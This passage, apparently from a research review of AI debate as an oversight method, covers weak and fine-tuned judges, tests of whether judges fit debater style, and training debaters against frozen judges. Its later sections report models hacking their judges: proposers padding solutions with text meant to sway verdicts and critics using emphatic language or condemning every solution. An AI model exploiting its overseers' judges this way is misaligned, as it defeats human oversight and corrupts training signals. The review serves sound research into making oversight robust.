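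In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a judge's verdicts on the same program with and without a critic. The task was to construct a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number s. The proposed program rejected s only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, when every other node is a child of the root. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found no error and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and rejected the program.

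In the other case, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0 that the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Written reasoning that looks like a check is therefore not enough, and someone has to compare it with the program.

The evidence for the diagnostic is limited. No human has confirmed Claude Opus's ratings, and each percentage comes from 51 to 89 verdicts. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues also caution that the diagnostic does not apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned answers. In George and colleagues' results, the GPT-4o mini judge gained from debaters with no advantage in ability, which the diagnostic would not predict.

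The judge without a critic also needs careful preparation, or the debate will look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues' original instructions told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer and construct its own check. When they shortened the instructions for the Qwen3.5-35B judge, its macro-F1 rose only from 83.3% to 84.7% with debate, but from 69.2% to 77.4% with consultancy. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the original instructions and Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the advantage was only 3.3 points. Researchers who spend much more time improving a debate judge than a blind one could create a similar advantage by accident.

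Kenton and colleagues' 2026 results fit the idea that debate helps most when the judge can do little alone. With a weakened judge, adding the proposer's rebuttal after the critic's speech raised validation accuracy almost to that of the standard judge without the rebuttal. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, rebuttals added almost nothing, and judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict with or without the rebuttals 94–99% of the time. But Kenton and colleagues were training their debaters, which may have made the later speeches more useful.

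### Editing the transcript and comparing verdicts

Reviewers can edit the debate transcripts given to a judge and see which changes affect its verdict. They can do this even when the judge is tuned to give only a verdict, which leaves them no reasoning to read.

Researchers have run several tests of this kind on untuned judges. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) changed the speaking order and the names of the two sides in debates about 200 news items, half of them fake, and measured how far the judge's scores moved on a 35-point scale. Khan and colleagues wrote debater prompts that never mention positions A and B or the opponent's name, so they could swap the speeches without running a new debate. Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant defending its own answer, to test whether more text was enough. The second consultant did not significantly help one judge and made the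 other worse.

Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate about one claim helped judges with a related claim. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, they asked judges about an accident in 2000. Human judges were right about the related claims 58.4% of the time, which was close to the 57.6% for the debated claims but not significantly better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs was right 51.0% of the time. The same test would suit a tuned judge, because a judge that has understood an argument should sometimes be able to apply it to another question.

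The tests in the next table are suggestions for tuned judges, not reports of experiments.

| Change to the transcript | Expected if the judge weighs arguments | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute speeches from a debate about another question | Accuracy falls to about the blind judge's level | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Substitute them, and assign the side that was correct in the other debate to either answer at random | The verdict favours neither side's speeches | The verdict follows the speeches of the side that was correct |
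| Put replies before the speeches they answer | Accuracy falls where the reply was decisive | Accuracy never changes |
| Insert a false step in the correct debater's argument and let the opponent expose it | Confidence in that debater falls | Confidence stays the same |
| Replace each speech with one of similar length and tone that contains no evidence | Accuracy falls to about the blind judge's level | Accuracy hardly changes |

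In the second test, the speeches no longer contain any argument about the question. If the judge still prefers those written for a correct answer, it must be responding to something else, such as a more confident tone.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a test like the last one outside debate, comparing language model judges that received real explanations, empty placebo explanations or none. Their accuracies were 47.9%, 45.8% and 45.0%, with no significant differences. Without the placebo, the 2.9-point difference between real explanations and none might have looked like a benefit of the explanations' content.

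In all of these tests, a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than no change. A judge whose verdicts stay the same after the arguments are removed cannot have been relying on them, but a judge that never followed the arguments may still lose accuracy because the unusual transcript confuses it.

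## Testing whether the judge has fitted particular debaters

A judge that uses the transcript may still have fitted the debaters' style, meaning that it relies on features such as length, tone or the number of quotations that mark the correct side only for the debaters it was trained on. Other features depend on which answer is being defended. For example, a debater with the wrong answer may fail to explain away a verified quotation, and a judge that notices this should also do well with other debaters.

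### How correct labels can teach a style

A judge can fit a debater's style even when every training label is right. Suppose the side with more quotations is correct in 700 of 1,000 training debates. When the judge has nothing else to go on, it minimizes log loss by giving that side a probability of 70%. A new debater model might pad its false answers with quotations, so that the side with more of them is correct only 40% of the time. A judge that still picks that side is then wrong in 60% of debates. Testing on more debates by the first model would not reveal the problem, because the side with more quotations is usually correct in them.

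Such differences can arise because a model argues less fluently for an answer it takes to be false, but the false side does not always sound weaker. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They counted a position as a model's belief if the model gave the same answer when they repeated and reworded the question. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, it rated the ones against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and examples.

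The questions had no correct answers, so the study could not measure judge accuracy. But its results suggest that a judge tuned on these models' debates might learn to count clarity and evidence against a speaker, which would be a bad rule for judging any debater whose best evidence is on the true side.

Older fine-tuned judges relied heavily on style. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four of them on pairs where the wrong answer was better written than the right one. These judges compared ordinary answers, not debates, and were trained on labels from people or GPT models. Across four sets of pairs, they chose correctly between 17% and 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, scored 64–77%.

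The judges' training data may not be the only cause. A fine-tuned DeBERTa model, which classifies text rather than generating it, usually did better than the four judges. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained to produce fluent text also prefer fluent text when they judge.

### Whether accuracy rises with the debaters' strength

*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* includes a graph in which the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 judge rises with the debaters' Elo rating. This may be because stronger debaters make the truth easier to find, which would be good news for debate. But a commenter pointed out that the judge was trained on debates by GPT-4o, the strongest debater. Debates by GPT-4o mini, and even more so by GPT-3.5, would look less like the training set, and the judge's accuracy might fall for that reason alone. The graph can't separate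 these two explanations.

The commenter found it harder to explain why the Elo ratings followed the same order. They thought best-of-4 sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, would be a better test, but in the graph it did not seem to raise GPT-4o's rating.

George replied that the confidence intervals were too wide to show a difference between those two ratings. He added that an untuned judge gave the debaters roughly the same ratings, so their order did not depend on the tuned judge's training data. He also said the graph would look much the same if a separate judge were tuned on each debater's own debates and the ratings came from an untuned judge. Each debater would then argue before the judge tuned on its own debates, so unfamiliarity could not produce the trend.

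The last point answers the objection well as the commenter put it, but George gave no figures for it, and it leaves two questions open. The first is whether any single judge does well with debaters it has not encountered, because testing a judge only on its own debater provides no evidence of this.

The second is what each judge learned from its debater. Suppose a debater's tone always reveals which answer it believes, and the judge follows the tone. The judge will then be right as often as the debater's beliefs are, perhaps 70% of the time for a weak model and 80% for a strong one. Judge accuracy would rise with debater strength even though no judge had weighed an argument.

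Stable Elo ratings also do not establish whether a judge has fitted particular debaters, because they record who wins, not whether the winner was right. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), six of seven judges ranked four debater models in the same order. One of the six was contaminated, meaning it had already trained on the benchmark's questions. Judges can therefore agree on who debates best while differing in how they reach their verdicts.

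A more decisive experiment would be to tune the judge on GPT-3.5's debates and test it on GPT-4o's. Accuracy should fall with GPT-4o, the stronger debater, if familiarity explains the trend, and rise if debater strength explains it.

### The attempt to train on debaters of mixed skill

An obvious remedy for style fitting is to train the judge on several debaters. George and colleagues tried this with debaters ranging in skill from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. They report only that the results were negative, and guess that the judge eventually learned to ignore the debates.

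Weak debates could have this effect by diluting the useful ones. Suppose that the side with the more careful reasoning is correct in 80% of GPT-4o's debates but in only 50% of GPT-3.5's. In an equal mixture, it is correct 65% of the time. A judge that favors the more careful side can then lower its log loss by at most 0.07 bits per debate, compared with 0.28 bits in GPT-4o's debates alone. A judge that could tell weak debates from strong ones could still use the strong ones fully, but it would also have to learn the difference, and the main experiment's 500 transcripts may be too few for that.

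The failure could also mean that the earlier gains came from the judge picking up on the debaters' style. If the stylistic cues that hint at the correct verdict differ between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, mixing the two makes each cue less reliable. A judge that had relied on such cues would then keep little of its advantage, while one that had learned to assess arguments should have kept more.

The guess that the judge ignores the debates is easy to test with the blind judge and the substituted speeches described earlier, but George and colleagues report neither comparison.

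### How well tuned judges handle newer models

Singh and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on changing the models, in a study of the "shelf life" of tuned judges that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The judges in that study had to pick the correct one of two solutions and read no debates.

The main set of problems came from DeepScaleR, which contains about 40,000 olympiad-style math problems. Singh and colleagues divided nine models from 2024 and early 2025 into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. Both solutions in a pair came from the same model, so the judge could not succeed by learning which model was usually right, but it could still learn how a particular model's wrong solutions differ in style from its right ones.

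The base models for fine-tuning were Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. Each learned from about 70,000 examples from either the weak group or the strong group, and never from its own solutions. GPT-4o wrote explanations and verdicts for these examples. There were three training recipes: supervised tuning on the explanations that ended in the right verdict, DPO on pairs of right and wrong judgments, and a combination of the two losses.

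The table gives accuracy on problems that were not in the training set. A judge had to be right in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

| Base model and recipe | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 46.1% | 41.9% | 44.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 39.6% | 40.9% |
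| Llama 8B, both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B, supervised | 45.9% | 41.9% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B, supervised | 47.5% | 46.6% | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 24B, both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |
| Average | 54.5% | 50.9% | 53.4% | 55.0% |

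Every judge trained on weak models did worse on solutions by strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, and Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges are not future-proof. The drop is poor evidence of fitting, however, because the untuned models also averaged lower on the strong group's solutions (31.6%) than on the weak group's (35.1%). That difference of 3.5 points is almost the same as the tuned judges' average drop of 3.6, so the strong models' solutions were apparently just harder to judge.

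Comparing two judges on the same solutions avoids this problem. On the strong group's solutions, judges trained on that group beat judges trained on the weak group in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by 4.1 on average. The gains were smallest with supervised tuning alone. On the weak group's solutions, judges trained on the strong group scored only 1.1 points lower on average than those trained on the weak group, and three of the nine scored higher. So training on the stronger models was the safer choice.

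Most of what the judges learned from weak models carried over to strong ones. Training on weak models raised average accuracy on the strong group's solutions by 19.3 points, from 31.6% to 50.9%, which is about five sixths of the 23.4-point gain from training on strong models.

Singh and colleagues also trained the DPO judges from the weak models further on strong ones. The next table gives the judges' accuracy on the weak group's solutions first, then on the strong group's.

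| Base model | Trained on weak | Trained on weak, then strong | Trained on strong only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 39.4% / 33.9% | 40.1% / 37.2% | 39.6% / 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.4% / 54.9% | 55.3% / 54.8% | 57.2% / 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 68.6% / 65.4% | 66.8% / 66.1% | 66.3% / 69.7% |

They conclude that this continual training gives a more balanced judge. The gap between the two groups did shrink, but for Ministral only because accuracy on the weak group's solutions fell. On the strong group's solutions, continual training raised accuracy by 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral and 0 for Ministral. All three judges remained about 4 points below one trained on strong models from the start, so judging by these figures, training a new judge works better than updating an old one.

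New problems reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were less accurate on new problems than on fresh solutions to their training problems. The average difference was 4.9 points, and the largest was 10.2, for the Mistral judge with the combined recipe. The untuned models did about equally well on both sets of problems, so the new ones were not harder.

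All these effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where Singh and colleagues tested only the two Mistral models. Judges trained on the weak group lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on the strong group's solutions, and training on the strong group recovered 1.3 to 4.4 points. New questions lowered scores by 1.2 to 4.5 points.

A debate judge might do worse than these figures suggest. The wrong solutions were honest mistakes, whereas a debater with the wrong answer is trying to persuade the judge, and different models may do that in very different ways.

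### Testing each judge on every family of debaters

Researchers can run the same kind of comparison on debates by collecting transcripts from several families of debater models, fine-tuning one judge on each family, and testing every judge on every family. The judges should start from the same base model, be trained on the same number of debates about the same questions, and be tested only on new questions. A fine-tuned blind judge serves as the baseline.

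The figures in the next two tables are invented. In both, the blind judge is right 65% of the time. The first table shows judges with a general skill.

| Trained on (invented figures) | Tested on family A | Tested on family B | Tested on family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | **76%** | 79% | 71% |
| Family B | 75% | **80%** | 72% |
| Family C | 74% | 78% | **73%** |

The second table shows judges that have fitted their debaters.

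| Trained on (invented figures) | Tested on family A | Tested on family B | Tested on family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | **76%** | 67% | 64% |
| Family B | 66% | **80%** | 62% |
| Family C | 68% | 65% | **73%** |

The bold diagonal is the same in both tables, so researchers who tested each judge only on its own debaters could not tell the two cases apart. To measure fitting, researchers take the diagonal figure in each column and subtract the average of the other two. All the figures in a column come from the same test debates, so a family whose debates are hard to judge does not distort the result.

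In the first table, this own-family advantage is 1.5 points for each of A, B and C (for A, 76 − 74.5). In the second it is 9 points for A (76 − 67), 14 for B and 10 for C, an average of 11. On unfamiliar debaters, the judges in the first table beat the blind judge by 9.8 points, and those in the second beat it by 0.3. Two figures in the second table are below 65%, which could mean that a cue learned from one family misleads the judge on another. With 1,000 questions in each cell, sampling error in the average advantage would be somewhat under 1 point, so chance could explain part of the 1.5-point advantage but not the 11-point one.

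The same calculation on Singh and colleagues' averages gives an advantage of 4.1 points for the strong group and 1.1 for the weak group, or 2.6 overall. These figures are much closer to those in the first table than to those in the second.

The test should change only the debaters. Among the judges that Huang and colleagues examined, JudgeLM scored 82.4% on its own test set and 68.2% on PandaLM's, while PandaLM scored 69.0% on its own and 66.4% on JudgeLM's. The two judges scored an average of 8.4 points higher on their own test sets, but they also differed in their base models, instructions and sources of labels, any of which could account for part of the gap.

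None of the debate studies described so far includes a full table of this kind. When Wang and colleagues trained their judge of scam videos, they took one precaution against style fitting besides cross-fitting their debates. GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading arguments in the training debates and also rewrote the correct side's arguments in a similar style, so that the judge could not simply recognise the more lawyerly speech.

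But GPT-5.5 also wrote the misleading arguments in the robustness test, so the judge's resistance to them may be partly specific to the way GPT-5.5 misleads. Testing the judge on misleading arguments written by another model would show how much of that resistance is general.

### What more varied debates can and cannot repair

Adding debaters helps most when their habits conflict. If the side with more quotations is correct 70% of the time in one family of debaters and 30% in another, it is correct half the time in an equal mixture, and counting quotations no longer lowers the loss. Training is then more likely to teach the judge features that predict the correct side in both families.

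In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) measured such a benefit outside debate. They trained small models to predict from an AI agent's actions, and the responses to them, whether the agent would succeed at a task. The agents were built on DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini. The score in the table is the probability that the predictor ranks a random successful run above a random failed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

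| Trained on | Tested on DeepSeek | Tested on Qwen | Tested on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.763 |
| Qwen | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.861 |
| The other two models | 0.801 | 0.868 | 0.837 |
| All three | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.863 |

Predictors trained on one model averaged 0.858 on that model and 0.795 on the others. Training on two models raised the average on the third to 0.835, closing almost two thirds of the gap. Training on all three did not reduce the score on any of them. The larger pools also contained more runs, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the variety of models. The predictors also received a few labelled runs of each test task, which a debate judge would not have.

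A judge can also stay reliable while a new model changes during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers by four models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. The paper checked the judge's scores against an answer key on 25,600 samples per run. The judge's average score never exceeded the true accuracy of the answers, and longer answers did not score higher. But Qwen3-1.7B is small, and it was answering questions rather than trying to defeat an opponent. The experiment also did not test a judge calibrated on a single model, so it does not show that using four kept the judge reliable.

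Mixing families works less well if the judge can recognise which family a debater belongs to. In the quotation example, such a judge could favour the side with more quotations in one family and the side with fewer in the other. It would be right 70% of the time with both and might still fail with a third. Researchers therefore need to keep at least one family out of training, however many they include.

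Adding more models also cannot remove a habit that they all share. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, all four debaters, which came from three companies, made clearer arguments when arguing against their own beliefs. A judge could learn that cue from any of them and apply it to the rest, and the cross-family test would not distinguish this from general skill. Debates between people would be a useful extra test, because human debaters did not go through the same training. However, the 154 human debates that Michael and colleagues collected would give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points at 80% accuracy.

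A fixed collection also cannot include debaters that do not exist yet. A debater trained on the judge's verdicts will move towards whatever style that judge rewards, even if no earlier model wrote that way. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem outside debate, where a scoring model becomes less reliable as the model it trains changes. The researchers retrained the scoring model at intervals, giving more weight to the old examples that best matched the current outputs, and got better results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

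## Training debaters against a judge that stays fixed

After training a judge on collected debates, researchers can freeze its weights and use its verdicts to train the debaters. A frozen judge is simpler to run than one that changes during training, and a given score means the same at the end of a run as at the start. But its mistakes also stay the same, so the debaters can learn to exploit them during training.

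### How a verdict becomes a reward

When researchers assign the answers, each debater's reward is the judge's confidence in the answer that debater was assigned. If the judge gives answer A 70%, A's debater receives 0.7 and B's receives 0.3. When a proposer chooses its own answer and a critic attacks it, the proposer's reward is the judge's confidence that the answer is correct, and the critic gets the remainder. Neither scheme needs gold labels. One model is usually used for both roles, with different instructions for each.

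Training makes high-scoring speeches more probable. Many methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. If π₀(y) is the probability of speech y before training, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is a model that writes y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose 1% of speeches contain an appeal that raises the judge's confidence by 0.3, whether or not the answer is right, and speeches are otherwise alike. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters with settings equivalent to β = 1/14. At the optimum, the odds of a speech containing the appeal would rise by a factor of exp(0.3 × 14), or about 67, which would increase the share of such speeches from 1% to 40%.

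A judge may be wrongly swayed by a kind of appeal that appears in only one speech in a hundred. This flaw hardly lowers its accuracy in a test on collected debates, and the judge has seen too few examples to learn to discount the appeal. After debaters are trained against the judge, the same flaw could decide many debates, because training shifts the distribution of debates towards whatever the judge gets wrong in a debater's favour.

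Once debaters find the judge's flaw, they can exploit it on new questions. In one of their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of their mathematics problems. Its results on new problems suffered badly when the reward was based on correct answers, but much less when it was based on a judge's verdicts. They concluded that the ability to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than the ability to solve them, probably because the same weakness in a judge can be exploited on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

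### What to measure during training

The debaters' average reward is a poor measure of their progress. In self-play, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the average can stay level while both improve. Researchers instead have checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, debate earlier and later ones.

Researchers also need questions with gold labels to detect judge hacking. Judge accuracy is a good measure when researchers assign the answers, because exactly half of the debaters then defend a correct one. When the proposer chooses its own answer, the share of correct answers changes during training, so a judge that accepts every answer would appear to improve whenever more of the answers were correct.

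Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, TN the wrong ones it rejects and FP the wrong ones it accepts. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

MCC is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. It falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. To tell which, researchers check the share of correct answers the judge rejects, FN/(TP + FN). The last measure is the accuracy of the proposed answers themselves, (TP + FN) divided by all solutions.

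The figures below are invented, for 1,000 solutions at each stage.

| Measure | Before training | Proposer has learned to fool the judge | Critic has learned to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 480 of 600 | 630 of 650 | 225 of 750 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 100 of 400 | 300 of 350 | 5 of 250 |
| Judge accuracy | 78% | 68% | 47% |
| MCC | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 20% | 3% | 70% |
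| Accuracy of proposed answers | 60% | 65% | 75% |

In the last column, the judge is wrong more often than right, yet the answers are the best of the three. This can happen because the proposer learns from differences in reward. The judge still accepts 30% of correct solutions and only 2% of wrong ones, so a correct solution raises the proposer's chance of winning by 28 percentage points. In the middle column, the difference is only 11 points. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, also say that answers can improve without a rise in judge accuracy, as long as the verdicts are informative on average.

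### Training against a fine-tuned judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the main experiment with a fine-tuned frozen judge. The judge was the GPT-4-Turbo model tuned on human verdicts. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, which argued for assigned answers to questions about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. An earlier attempt at Anthropic, which used reinforcement learning to train Claude to give single speeches, did not significantly raise judge accuracy.

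The debaters first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. They then trained on their own debates with a variant of DPO, using pairs of speeches for the same side. Each debate had two turns, and both debaters spoke simultaneously in each turn.

To produce the pairs, the team chose one debater as the target and had it write two opening speeches against the same opponent opening. The debate continued separately from each opening, and the target wrote two speeches for each second turn, giving four complete transcripts and three pairs. Each second speech's score was the judge's confidence in the target at the end of that transcript, and each opening's score was the average over its two transcripts.

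Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 after the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 after the second. The openings score 0.7 and 0.4. Ordinary DPO would record only that the first is better. The variant gives the model a target probability for preferring the first,

σ(7 × (0.7 − 0.4)) = σ(2.1) = 0.89,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two openings that scored 0.50 and 0.49 would get a target of 0.52 and hardly affect the model, which is why the judge's calibration mattered. Two versions that transformed the confidence before using it beat a model trained by ordinary DPO in 67% and 71% of debates, and using the confidence directly worked slightly better still.

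Over training, the debaters' win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with those trained by imitation alone (p < 10⁻⁶). If each of the 433 questions had been debated only once, 4 points would be about two standard errors, so the p-value was presumably computed from repeated debates or from the trend across checkpoints. The p-value does not measure how much the gain would vary with other stories.

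The team trained consultants in the same way. After training, the judge accepted their answers about half the time, up from 36%, but it was no better at telling which consultants were right.

Two other forms of consultancy help explain the difference. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants together, though neither has seen the other's speeches. Averaged over checkpoints, judge accuracy was 68% with one consultant, 72% with ensembled consultancy, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from showing the judge a case for each side.

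Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, because judges were just as accurate on debates with only one turn. Without a second turn, debate and double consultancy are the same procedure at test time, so any difference between them must come from how the models were trained. Judges were equally accurate with both at the start of training. In the second half of training, every debate checkpoint produced more accurate verdicts than every consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultancy checkpoint. Training against an opponent therefore made the debaters' arguments more useful to the judge, even when the debaters gave no rebuttals.

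The use of evidence may partly explain this. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they did at the start of training. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated material from their first.

The team also had an untuned GPT-4o judge the same models. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Whatever made a debater more persuasive to the judge it trained against also worked on GPT-4o, whereas consultants seem to have learned more that was specific to their own judge. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because consultants' win rates varied less, and noise lowers a correlation more when the range is narrow. A high correlation also doesn't rule out judge hacking, since two models from the same developer may share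 weaknesses.

### Debate as a defence against reward hacking

In their main 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini model both as a proposer, which solves mathematics problems, and as a critic, which criticises solutions. The frozen judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with no fine-tuning. They compared this method with training the proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training it on the correct answers.

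Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text meant to influence the verdict rather than solve the problem. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its weights stayed fixed and only the solutions it read had changed.

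With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of collapsing.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers [(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63)]. That percentage is imprecise because the gap is small. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the share would be 23%. The researchers also did just one run of the training on correct answers, and they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent in their statistics.

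The researchers reasonably consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. Without gold labels, nobody can tell when a model is at its best, so a method whose results soon decline is hard to use. Debate did take longer to peak, because only half of each training batch taught the model to solve problems and the researchers had lowered the learning rate for stability.

The result depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues report that without this limit, the proposer's accuracy collapsed because long critiques swayed this judge so easily. Even with the limit, critics relied partly on emphatic language and trivial objections. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had little effect because it earned more reward by attacking solutions, and late in training it rarely conceded. The reward could also override instructions in a helpful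 way, as when proposers told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems anyway.

Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about dishonest critics in themselves, because they keep only the proposer's first answer when they use the finished model. The critic can therefore argue its side whether or not it is right, like a defence lawyer. But a word limit may keep a critic from explaining a subtle error, and the judge may then accept a solution it should reject. They suspect that strong optimisation will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

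### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment that used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, as both proposer and critic. The problems came from MATH, an older and easier set. Neither of the two judges was tuned, and the weaker one was Llama 3.1 8B.

With the weaker judge, the proposer's answers became more accurate during debate training. They ended up better than with training without a critic, but worse than with training on correct answers. The judge also rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly and the judge deferred to it. This matches the last column of the invented figures above. A correct solution was probably still more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the proposer kept improving even as it lost most debates.

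When a copy of the Qwen model served as judge, rejections of correct answers rose more slowly. But that judge was almost perfect at the start, and with that judge, training gave similar results with or without a critic.

The improvement in answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a single run and the experimenters put more work into the debate instructions than into those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and think the experimenters limited its written reasoning to 768 tokens for that reason. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to reason within that limit.

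### A cheaper test of the critic's role

Researchers at Arcadia Alignment studied the proposer and the critic separately, without changing any weights. They used 28 questions, which were programming tasks, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution. After reading each critique, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a probability that the solution was correct.

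From these scores they could calculate the effect of best-of-N for any N. If the solutions are ranked from 1, the worst, to 50, the best, then best-of-n picks the solution with rank i with probability

(i/50)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With n = 10, the top-ranked solution gets 18% of the choices, compared with 2% at random. Reversing the ranking in the same formula gives a stronger critic. The team could therefore strengthen either player without changing the other, but generating the debates cost about $500 per question.

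Without a critic, selecting the programs that the judge rated highest made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. On the puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic removed the decline on programming and reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs, but selecting the strongest critiques over ordinary ones made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks. Adding a rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs.

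A follow-up analysis suggests that the unoptimised critic helped because the method averages the judge's score for a solution over many critiques, which removes much of the noise in a single verdict. Averaging had a large effect, while selecting the harshest critiques had little, except on programming tasks with rebuttals.

The overall result also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming tasks, stronger critics helped because they were better at finding an input that made the program fail. On another, no critic could find such an input, and selecting critiques for persuasiveness lowered accuracy.

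One of the team's examples of a successful critique contains an error of its own. The task was to calculate how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a tree. For a centre with two neighbours, the critic correctly objected to the program's answer of 6, but it gave the right answer as 4. The right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first neighbour, one back, and three more on average to reach the other. After this critique, the judge rightly gave the program no chance of being correct, compared with 59% after a weaker critique, so the critic was rewarded for an argument that included a false calculation.

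### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Task | Frozen judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden stories, assigned answers | GPT-4-Turbo, tuned on human verdicts | Judge accuracy rose by 4 points |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Hard mathematics, proposer and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, untuned | Judge stayed reliable and answers improved |
| Qwen debaters, 2026 | Easier mathematics, proposer and critic | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | Answers improved and the judge rejected more correct ones |
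| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Programs, puzzles and Lean proofs | Qwen3.6-35B, untuned | Adding a critic helped, but optimising it added little |

The debates differ in how evenly they treat the two sides. In Arnesen and colleagues' debates, both sides spoke simultaneously and each defended the correct answer half the time. Both could use the same rhetorical tricks, so these would often cancel out, while evidence from the story favoured the correct side. In the mathematics experiments, the critic always argued for rejection and wrote its attack after reading the solution, so any trick that made the judge more suspicious helped the critic on every problem. This probably explains much of the harm to the judge in the Qwen experiment, where the critic also spoke last and had no strict word limit.

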